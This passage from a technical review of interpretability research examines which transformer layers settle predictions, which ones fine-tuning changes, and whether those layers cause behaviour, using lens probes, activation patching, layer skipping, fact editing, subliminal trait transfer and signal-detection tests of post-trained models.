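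Gupta and colleagues describe the candidate tokens from early layers as statistical guesses. However, a lens trained to match the final output tends to favour common tokens whenever a layer has little useful information. The results are therefore good evidence that the early layers have little information about the answer, but weaker evidence that the model is guessing.

### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, tried to measure how early a network reaches its final answer for a single example. At each layer of an image classifier, they used a nearest-neighbour probe, which takes the most common label among the 30 training images whose activations are most similar to those of a given image. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer.

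If the probes at five successive layers give "cat", "frog", "truck", "frog" and "frog", and the network's answer is "frog", the prediction depth is 4. The match at layer 2 doesn't count because the probe at layer 3 gives "truck". The measure uses the network's own answer, even when it is wrong.

Across four image datasets and three types of network, images that settled in early layers were also learned early in training. Networks trained on different samples of the data gave the same answer for these images more often, and their answers were more likely to be right. Mislabelled and confusing training images tended to settle in late layers.

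A misleading cue can also make a prediction settle early. When the researchers left photographs of birds against a blue sky out of the training data, the network tended to classify them as aeroplanes at an early layer. The prediction settled late for the same kind of photograph when it was in the training data with the label "bird". A low prediction depth is therefore compatible with surface pattern matching, since it can mean that an image resembles typical members of a class, including the wrong one.

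Later layers can make answers worse. On 100 images, the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. Baldock and colleagues chose these images for an extreme pattern of prediction depths, so the difference is not typical.

They left tests on language to later work. Belrose and colleagues ran one on Pythia 12B, using the tuned lens instead of nearest neighbours. On 11 multiple-choice tasks, questions whose answers settled in later layers also tended to be ones whose answers settled later in training. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, so the relationship holds in this model but is weak on some tasks.

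*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on recent models. The researchers applied the logit lens to reasoning models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3, and counted the tokens whose predictions first came close to the final output in about the last 15% of layers. Responses with a larger share of these tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.687, but individual results ranged from −0.657 to 0.976. The researchers sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which hides much of the variation between responses.

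Late settling went with wrong answers in the image classifiers, but usually with right answers in the reasoning models. This may be because function words and stock phrases settle early, so a response with more late-settling tokens may contain less filler. Because the relationship is not consistent, late settling is not a measure of how well a model has learned something.

### Patching activations from one run into another

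Unlike these readings, activation patching changes what the model does. Researchers copy activations from one run into another and observe the effect on the output. They can also copy activations between versions of the model from before and after post-training.

Gupta and colleagues patched activations from one task into another in Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model a film review to classify as positive or negative and recorded its activations at the position where it would answer. They then gave it a multiple-choice question with options A to D and replaced one layer's activations at the answer position with those from the film review.

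When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, because the remaining layers could use attention to gather the necessary information from the question. When they did it in a late layer, the model answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". By that point, the activations at the answer position determined which kind of answer the model would give. The switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the available options at the top.

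The experiment provides causal evidence, which a probe can't. But the experiment replaced the whole activation vector, so it doesn't show which part caused the effect.

### Skipping layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers build on the work of earlier ones. They used mainly Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. They ran each problem normally, then ran it again with one layer skipped, so that this layer added nothing to the residual stream. If a later layer *l* normally adds *c*<sub>l</sub> to the stream and adds *c̄*<sub>l</sub> after the skip, the effect on that layer is

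$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}$$

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect across all positions and problems, in case some layers matter only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much. When a layer was skipped only up to a certain position in the text, skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

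Some of this decline is built into the architecture. A layer can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it, so the top layer can't affect them at all. That would explain a gradual decline, but the drop near the middle was sharp. Under the logit lens, predictions also began to converge on the final output around the same layer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers information and builds on earlier results, while the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

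They then checked whether harder questions use more layers. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect *e* on later positions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. With the effects in reverse order, it is 3. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score did not increase for harder mathematics problems or for questions that needed more facts in sequence.

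How a model uses its layers seems to depend partly on its original training and may be hard to change later. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for the later steps of a calculation, especially when the training loss counted only the answers and not the questions. Fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic changed its use of layers only marginally. These results come from inspecting a few examples by hand.

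### Tests on other models

The pattern varies between models. Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers of Qwen 3 32B mostly worked independently, and that the model started combining information across positions only at around layer 40.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where layers switch from mostly cancelling parts of the residual stream to mostly reinforcing them. In Qwen2.5 models and versions trained to reason at length, the switch usually came between 55% and 75% of the way through the network. It came no later in the reasoning versions, and harder tasks did not consistently move it. Two measures based on the logit lens usually placed the switch later, but one was unstable, giving layer 20 on one task and layer 1 on another for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

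In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the idea that late layers only make small refinements. They removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When they scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle or late layers also caused large drops in performance. On GSM8K, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including the last, cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

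Song and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning relies on the deeper layers, but it may only show that the model needs those layers to write each token correctly. A damaged model has many chances to make a mistake in a written solution, and every wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one. The skipping experiments held the text fixed when measuring later positions, so they excluded errors that spread this way. Late layers can therefore be essential for a written solution without computing intermediate results for other layers to use.

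*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested the pattern on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. The study covered 26 models from seven families, some trained to predict the next amino acid and others to fill in hidden ones. For the second group, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect on hidden amino acids at other positions.

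In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation, and this pattern was often clearer in larger models. In one family, ESM2, the larger models already predicted the effects of mutations well by the middle layers and improved only a little after that. The pattern is therefore not specific to human language or to next-token prediction.

ESM3, which learns from protein structure as well as sequence, was an exception. Its performance on mutations hardly improved until after the first 60% of its layers. Its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar in the early layers and diverged at about the point where performance began to improve. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly bring the two kinds of data into a common form. If so, the kind of data a model learns from can change which layers improve its performance most.

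### Late layers and deeper understanding

Using more layers is not evidence of deeper understanding. Models did not consistently use more of the network on harder problems, and those trained to reason at length got better results without using more layers per token. Hu, Zhou and Zhang suggest that these models improve by reasoning over longer texts. Deeper models still generally performed better among the 132 open models that Csordás and colleagues compared, even after accounting for width.

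A change in the upper layers is also hard to interpret. If fine-tuning on baking documents changes only those layers, and the model then gives 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, it may have learned only a new output for its existing representation of cakes and ovens. Even so, it could use the number later in a longer answer, because the "450" it wrote becomes part of its input.

One way to separate these possibilities is to ask a question that depends on the temperature but allows only a one-word answer, such as whether a tray rated to 400°F is safe for baking the cake. The model then can't write the temperature first. If its answer changes from "yes" to "no", and the training documents never mentioned trays, the new temperature has probably affected more than the model's choice of number.

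## Which layers fine-tuning changes and which ones matter

Comparisons of a language model before and after fine-tuning usually show the biggest differences in the last few layers. But in several experiments, training layers nearer the middle gave better results, and the layers a fine-tuned model relies on for a task are often not the ones that changed most. These findings seem to conflict mainly because the experiments measure different ways a layer can "matter".

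### Measuring how much a layer changed

The most direct measure compares weights. For each layer, researchers subtract the old weights from the new ones, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

$$\Delta W_\ell=\sqrt{\sum_{W\in\text{layer }\ell}\lVert W^{\text{after}}-W^{\text{before}}\rVert^2}$$

Some researchers divide the change in weights by the size of the original weights, because the same change is proportionally much larger for weights near 1 than for weights near 1,000. Reordered hidden units are rarely a problem in this comparison, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

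Other measures compare activations. Researchers run the same texts through both models and record each layer's output. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors for a text align in direction.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between texts instead. If a layer of the base model gives two cake recipes similar vectors and a legal contract a very different one, CKA checks whether the same layer still does so after fine-tuning. The calculation puts a layer's vectors into a matrix *H*, with one row per text, and subtracts the average row. The matrix *K* = *HH*<sup>⊤</sup> then contains the dot product for every pair of texts. With *b* for the base model and *f* for the fine-tuned one,

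$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_bK_f)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_b^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_f^2)}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the relations between the texts are the same up to a common scale. When each text has only one activation, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' activations. Suppose three texts have activations of −1, 0 and 1 in the base model:

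| Activations after fine-tuning | What changed | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | All three shifted by 10 | 1 |
| −2, 0, 2 | All three doubled | 1 |
| 1, 0, −1 | All three changed sign | 1 |
| −1, 1, 0 | Two texts swapped places | 0.25 |

CKA therefore ignores shifts, uniform scaling and changes of sign. With longer vectors, it also ignores any rotation. This is reasonable when comparing two networks trained separately, where a given direction has no shared meaning, but more questionable when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning rotated layer 20's output but left layer 21's weights unchanged, those weights would no longer match their input, yet CKA at layer 20 would still be 1.

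CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along another, the first counts 10,000 times as much in the formula. Fine-tuning could replace the second direction and CKA would still be about 0.9999. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, cites earlier work in which researchers manipulated CKA without changing much what a network did. Billa therefore also uses Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the difference that remains.

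Comparing activations alone cannot show which layers' weights changed, because a difference after layer 60 may come from weights that changed in layer 5.

### Why the last layers usually change most

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation vector moved by less than 1 in most layers but by more than 12 at the end. CKA can't detect this shift because it subtracts the average first. The weights followed a similar pattern when the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves. Its attention weights moved by about 0.05 in the early layers and by more than 0.10 in the last one.

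Billa found the same trend in a much wider range of models, including two that are not transformers. In 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, activations changed more in layers closer to the output. Architecture mostly determined how concentrated the change was. The last layer accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2, averaged over several training objectives.

One possible reason is that training moves the weights of later layers further. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the trend should have disappeared. It did in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, where the slope of change against layer position fell from 0.131 to zero. In GPT-2 the slope rose from 0.513 to 0.605, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model also kept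 a clear slope. These figures are for further training on next-token prediction. With some other objectives, the trend vanished or reversed in most of the models tested. Billa didn't test instruction data. Change in later layers can therefore come partly from how training distributes its updates and partly from the model itself, in proportions that vary with the model, its size and the training objective.

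Reinforcement learning doesn't always follow the trend. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model's representations changed most around layer 12, in the middle of the network, and stayed fairly stable in the early and late layers. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) found that weights changed much more when models trained on GSM8K mathematics problems than on science questions or code. The distribution of these changes across layers also varied by model.

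### Rotations and scaling in the weight matrices

The size of a change says nothing about its structure, which He and Cao (2026) studied in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as *W* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup>. This breaks the matrix into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, with a singular value for each pair that gives the strength of the connection. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two models post-trained from it and found that post-training did roughly this to each matrix:

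$$W_{\text{post}}\approx (UQ)\,(\alpha\Sigma)\,(VQ)^{\top}$$

Fine-tuning multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor *α* in every layer, and it applied nearly the same rotation *Q* to the input and output directions. In the model trained to reason at length, however, one type of attention matrix had consistently higher scaling than the others.

He and Cao then undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices. The instruction-tuned model's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 85.14% to zero. When they copied the rotation from the intact side to the damaged one, accuracy recovered to 84.53%. They conclude that the shared rotation encodes the core of what a model learns in post-training.

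The experiment shows that the two sides have to match, but small weight changes of many kinds can produce a shared rotation. Take a matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}$$

This changes the matrix by about 1%, but it rotates both the input and output directions by 22.5° because the two singular values are so close together. Undoing the rotation on only one side would change the matrix by almost 40%. Such an intervention can destroy a model regardless of what the fine-tuning taught it. A uniform scaling factor also doesn't show that every layer contributes equally to new behaviour.

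### Training only some of the layers

A more practical test is to train some layers and freeze the rest. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo2 model into five equal blocks of layers and used LoRA to train different combinations. The best results on GSM8K came from blocks away from both ends:

| Model | Best blocks, counted from the input | Accuracy | Accuracy with LoRA in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
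| OLMo2-7B | Second | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo2-13B | Second to fourth | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo2-32B | Second and third | 32% | 29% |

Training only the first block gave 22% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 25% for the largest model. For the smallest model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% when all layers were trained.

The 37.5% figure comes from layers between 20% and 40% of the way from input to output. The best combination also differed between models. Reporting the highest-scoring of several combinations tends to exaggerate its advantage, and the two larger models gained only three percentage points.

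Training only the last layers gives poor results more consistently. When OLMo2-13B was divided into ten blocks and only one was trained, accuracy on a test of recognising toxic language was 45.0% for the first block, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last. This fits the layer-skipping experiments, in which late layers mostly refined the current prediction. If only the last layers can change, the model can learn to use existing information differently when it writes a token, but the earlier layers cannot learn to compute anything new.

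Zhao and colleagues suggest, on weaker evidence, that middle layers combine new knowledge with old, while the last layers overwrite what was there. For example, exchanging blocks between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-13B changed the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by no more than 0.003. They also note that correct next-token predictions become readable only in the last layers of OLMo2-32B. But Chen, Han and Miyao found a similar late jump for ordinary text in many models, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

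A brief calibration run can help researchers choose which layers to train when they can train only a few. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used one to select 12 of a model's 36 layers. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 25% lower than with 12 random layers, 12% lower than with the first 12 and 18% lower than with the last 12. The gap to random selection was 4.10, which implies a perplexity of about 12.3 for the selected layers. Training all 36 layers gave a much lower perplexity of 5.75.

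In other settings, training a single layer is enough. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, trained robot-control models that combine a vision-language network with a second transformer, called an action expert, which produces the robot's movements. On five simulated tasks, training one layer of the action expert did about as well as training every layer of both networks. On one of the tasks, training any one of the action expert's 18 layers alone gave a final success rate between 88.0% and 95.3%, while training a single layer of the language network gave between 48.7% and 92.9%.

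The robot model already succeeded 40–60% of the time before this training, so training the chosen layer only had to improve an existing skill. And if training nearly any one of the 18 layers works, success with one doesn't show that the skill is located in that layer.

### Middle-layer change and better performance

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) produced 1,070 fine-tuned models from 12 base models and ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and traditional language tasks. They did not restrict training to particular layers. Weight change grew towards the upper layers, but the correlation between weight change and improvement in accuracy was highest about 60% of the way through the network.

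This evidence supports the importance of middle layers more strongly than a few hand-picked training runs would, because it covers many models and datasets. But it doesn't show that changes in the middle layers caused the improvement. Harada and colleagues also found that models improved more when they trained on text that they already predicted well. Such data might both raise accuracy and change the middle layers, without the change in the layers causing the gain in accuracy. The upper layers may have to change for any new style of answer, whether or not the answers get better, which would make their changes large but a poor guide to performance.

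The researchers also measured how many independent directions the layers used to represent the training texts. Fine-tuning barely changed the number below the 60% point, but noticeably increased it above that point. The researchers interpret this as fine-tuning expanding what the model can represent, though the new directions could carry details of format as well as knowledge.

### Whether the layers that change most cause the behaviour

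Activation patching can show which parts of a fine-tuned model produce its answers, but there are too many connections to test one at a time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without running a separate test for each.

An edge is a connection from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. EAP compares a normal text with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the task. For a film review, this could mean masking the word "tedious". It then measures how much the corruption changes the signal along each edge, and multiplies that by how sensitive the model's performance is to the signal:

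$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)^{\top}\,\Delta a_{v,x}\right]\right|$$

Here *u* is the sending component, *v* is the receiving one, and Δ*a* is the change in the input to *v* that comes from *u*. Performance is the model's score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. If the gradient is (2, −1) and Δ*a* is (0.5, 0.2), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change. It also averages over texts before taking the absolute value, so an edge that helps on some texts and hurts on others can get a score near zero.

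Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used EAP in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. When they kept only the 400 highest-scoring edges, the models retained at least 90% of their performance in the settings tested.

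Because EAP relies on an approximation, they also patched these edges directly, replacing their signals with those from corrupted texts. This lowered performance by 79–86%, while patching 400 random edges lowered it by 44–67%. The selected edges matter more, but the large drop from patching random edges suggests that the task does not depend on the selected edges alone.

The layers with the most important edges were often not the ones that changed most. Measured by CKA, fine-tuning altered representations most in roughly the last tenth of each network. Attention patterns changed across many layers, while the EAP scores were concentrated in a few. Li and colleagues describe change and importance as largely uncorrelated, based on comparing their distributions across layers. They don't report a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

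EAP finds the edges that a fine-tuned model uses for a task, not the edges that fine-tuning changed, and the base model may have used many of them already. For example, an attention head that finds the answer in a passage could be essential before and after fine-tuning without having changed. So a mismatch between the important layers and the changed layers is not very surprising, and it doesn't show that the changes in the last layers had no effect.

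A second experiment tested the changes themselves more directly. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different task, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks relied on the same components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components and repeated the fine-tuning, performance on the other task was 2–84% better, in relative terms, than after ordinary fine-tuning. But freezing any large part of a model might reduce forgetting, so the result would be more convincing with a comparison that froze random components.

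Swapping layers between two fine-tuned models shows more directly which changes produce a difference in behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 64-layer model trained by reinforcement learning to write code, which differed in how often their programs timed out. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced nearly all of this difference, and layers 24 to 31 alone accounted for about half. The weights in the middle layers had changed only slightly more than average, so measuring the size of the change would hardly have singled them out.

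Sometimes the layers that change most do contain the relevant mechanism. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a robot model and found that fine-tuning mainly changed the final third of its backbone, where the researchers also found programs tied to particular positions in space. A large change can therefore be a useful clue to where the mechanism is, but confirming it requires a separate test. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest CKA difference at the third-to-last layer across different wordings and repeated training runs, but the researchers still class this as correlational evidence.

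The best layer for detecting a change can also differ from the best layer for using it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined small models trained on documents about false claims, including one about baking cakes. It subtracted the base model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. Words related to the training topic were easiest to read from this difference in the last layer. But adding the difference back to the activations to steer what the model wrote worked best in the middle layer, out of four positions tested.

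### Locating a fact and editing it

Similar problems arise with individual facts. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, tries to find where a model carries the information needed to complete a statement such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers first add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the model fail. They then restore the original activations at one layer, or at a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the right answer's probability returns:

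$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best layer for editing a fact is the one where its tracing effect is largest. They edited 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix to make the model give a new answer. They edited each fact at different layers and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

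The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and another model. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where one might expect the location of the original fact to matter more. Across all these variants, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise,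 the variant most like causal tracing.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Causal tracing finds where the original information travels, but an edit can work from any layer where it can override that information.

A successful edit may also be shallow. The paraphrases in these tests kept the subject's exact name, and none of the measures checked whether the model used the new fact in related reasoning. Edits at almost every layer could therefore succeed while leaving the new fact poorly integrated with the model's other knowledge.

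### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all the cases so far, the training data has an obvious connection to what the model learns. Cloud and colleagues discovered an exception, called subliminal learning, in which one language model, the teacher, can pass a trait to another, the student, through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

Zhao and Zhong (2026) describe a typical experiment in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model that its favourite colour was emerald and asked it to write lists of numbers. They then trained a student model, which had started from the same weights as the teacher, on the numbers without showing it the instruction. The student became more likely to name the teacher's colour, or a similar one, as its favourite.

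The transfer was often imprecise. Researchers measured how much the probability of 30 possible answers per category, such as colours or animals, increased across different models and kinds of data. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer increased more than that of the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. This suggests that the student had learned something broader than a link between certain numbers and one word.

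Researchers disagree about which layers carry the trait, and the critical layers depend on the set-up. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises work that attributes the transfer to the early layers and to a small set of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Zhao and Zhong credit Schrodi and colleagues with identifying these tokens. *Channel Location* repeated part of that analysis and found that the final matrix, which converts activations into token probabilities, also contributed, though far less than in the paper's own main set-up. It also describes experiments on handwritten digits in which the trait still passed after researchers reset the hidden layers, as long as the output layers were compatible.

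If early layers are critical in language models, that is another reason not to equate the lower layers with surface wording. The number lists contain no words about colours, but what the student learns from them later affects its answers to ordinary questions.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a change at a single layer could reproduce more complex traits. Student models learned subliminally to imitate a small random network and to count letters. Separately, the researchers froze a model and optimised one fixed vector to add to its activations at one layer. The vector matched the subliminal student at imitating the network. On letter counting, it reproduced only part of the improvement, raising accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while subliminal training reached 59.8%.

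### Size of change, sufficiency and causal role

How much fine-tuning changes a layer, whether training that layer alone is enough, and what the layer does in the finished model are three separate questions. The answers can differ even in a network with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. Both weights start at 1, so the network returns its input. Suppose fine-tuning trains the network to double its input, and ends with a weight of 1.25 in the lower layer and 1.6 in the upper one, which together multiply the input by 2.

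| Measurement | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weight | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Output for an input of 1 if only this layer trains | 2 | 2 |
| Output after setting this layer's weight to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Output after returning only this layer to its old weight | 1.6 | 1.25 |

Fine-tuning changed the upper layer more than twice as much as the lower one, but either layer could have learned the task alone, and the finished network needs both. Setting a layer's weight to zero doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because it would have broken the original network too. Restoring the layer's old weight does isolate that effect, and here it shows that the change in the upper layer contributed more.

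CKA and weight distance measure how much fine-tuning changes a layer. Training only the middle layers of OLMo2, or one layer of a robot model, tests whether changing those layers alone is enough. EAP and causal tracing estimate the role of components in a finished model. Hase and colleagues in effect tested whether a layer's estimated role predicts whether changing that layer alone is enough, and found that it doesn't.

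Real networks are more complicated because changes in one layer can affect others. When Jia and colleagues trained a single action layer, attention also shifted in later layers whose weights were frozen. Those later layers may have been essential to the improved performance, even though their weights did not change.

A large change near the output is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something only superficially. Fine-tuning on the false baking temperature might change the upper layers most because they have to produce "450" instead of "350". But a smaller change in the lower layers might cause the model to reject a tray rated to 400°F. Rewinding the upper layers and asking about the tray again would help show which change causes the rejection.

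## Whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it answers

A model may call a true statement false because its activations don't encode whether the statement is true, or because they encode it in a form that doesn't affect the answer. The first is a problem with the representation, and the second is a problem with the readout, the process that turns what the model represents into an answer. Post-training could change either one, but the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that it mostly leaves the representation unchanged.

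Laubrock (2026) tested this in *Represented but misread*, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The study compared probe results with the models' own answers.

### Sensitivity and bias

A model can get a low score because it can't tell two classes apart, or because it prefers one answer regardless of the question. Laubrock separated these with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement. Suppose a judge has to spot texts written by an AI. The hit rate is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. Sensitivity is

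$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.69) is about 0.5 and *z*(0.31) is about −0.5.

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often right | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Often wrong | 31% | 69% | −1.0 |
| Says "AI" to almost everything | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| As good as the first judge, but reluctant to say "AI" | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |

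A bias raises or lowers both rates together, so it can't produce a negative d′ by itself. A clearly negative value means the judge finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts.

Laubrock calculated d′ from the models' preferences, not their final answers. The score for each text was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". If a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text 76% of the time, d′ is about 1.0; if it does so 24% of the time, d′ is about −1.0. Final answers would have shown little, because in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The results therefore describe how a model ranks texts, not how often it answers correctly.

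### Recognising AI-written text

The authorship task used 300 German chat messages, 103 passages from a local newspaper and 238 textbook summaries, with both human and AI writing in each set. Probes two-thirds of the way through the networks separated human from AI writing well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the summaries.

The models' own answers were much worse, with many d′ values close to zero or negative. With identical prompts, the post-trained model had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). In Gemma 3 12B, d′ for the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. In Qwen3 8B, d′ for the newspaper passages fell from −0.36 to −1.01.

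This decline averaged −0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with all three. The newspaper passages came from just 14 articles. Other researchers can't repeat this part of the study because the texts are confidential, under copyright or lack their writers' consent to publication.

Good probe results don't show that the models have a sophisticated concept of AI writing, because a classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well or better. The useful cues also depended on the kind of text. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper passages and applied them to the chats, d′ was typically about −0.5, which is worse than chance.

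A negative d′ may therefore come from a fixed rule that suits some texts and not others. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chats as signs of an AI. The AI-written textbook summaries were more formal than the human ones, but in the chats, the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI did. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt helped most models, which suggests that they had partly relied on the wrong cues. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

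### Judging negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a task with public data. The models judged 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, which gives a d′ of 4.54, the highest possible value for this many pairs. Several base models nevertheless answered badly:

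| Model | d′ of answers, base | d′ of answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about a quarter or less, so their values are less reliable.

A probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" gave a d′ of −1.28 for the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 for the Apertus base model on negated statements. These models may have represented whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, d′ on the same test rose to 0.69 and 3.05, which suggests that fine-tuning also changed how the models represented truth at the point where they answer. The probe trained directly on negated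 statements couldn't show an improvement because its score was already at the maximum.

For statements about a wider range of facts, the base models' answers were already nearly as good as the probes, and post-training made little difference to most of them. Post-training seems to have helped most where a model represented the truth but didn't use it.

The training data may explain why results on the two tasks went in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and a sample of the data for Apertus. By count or estimate, each dataset contained well over 2,000 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but the search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation in two models, and a search for fixed patterns can miss requests with unusual wording.

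### Stitching base and fine-tuned models together

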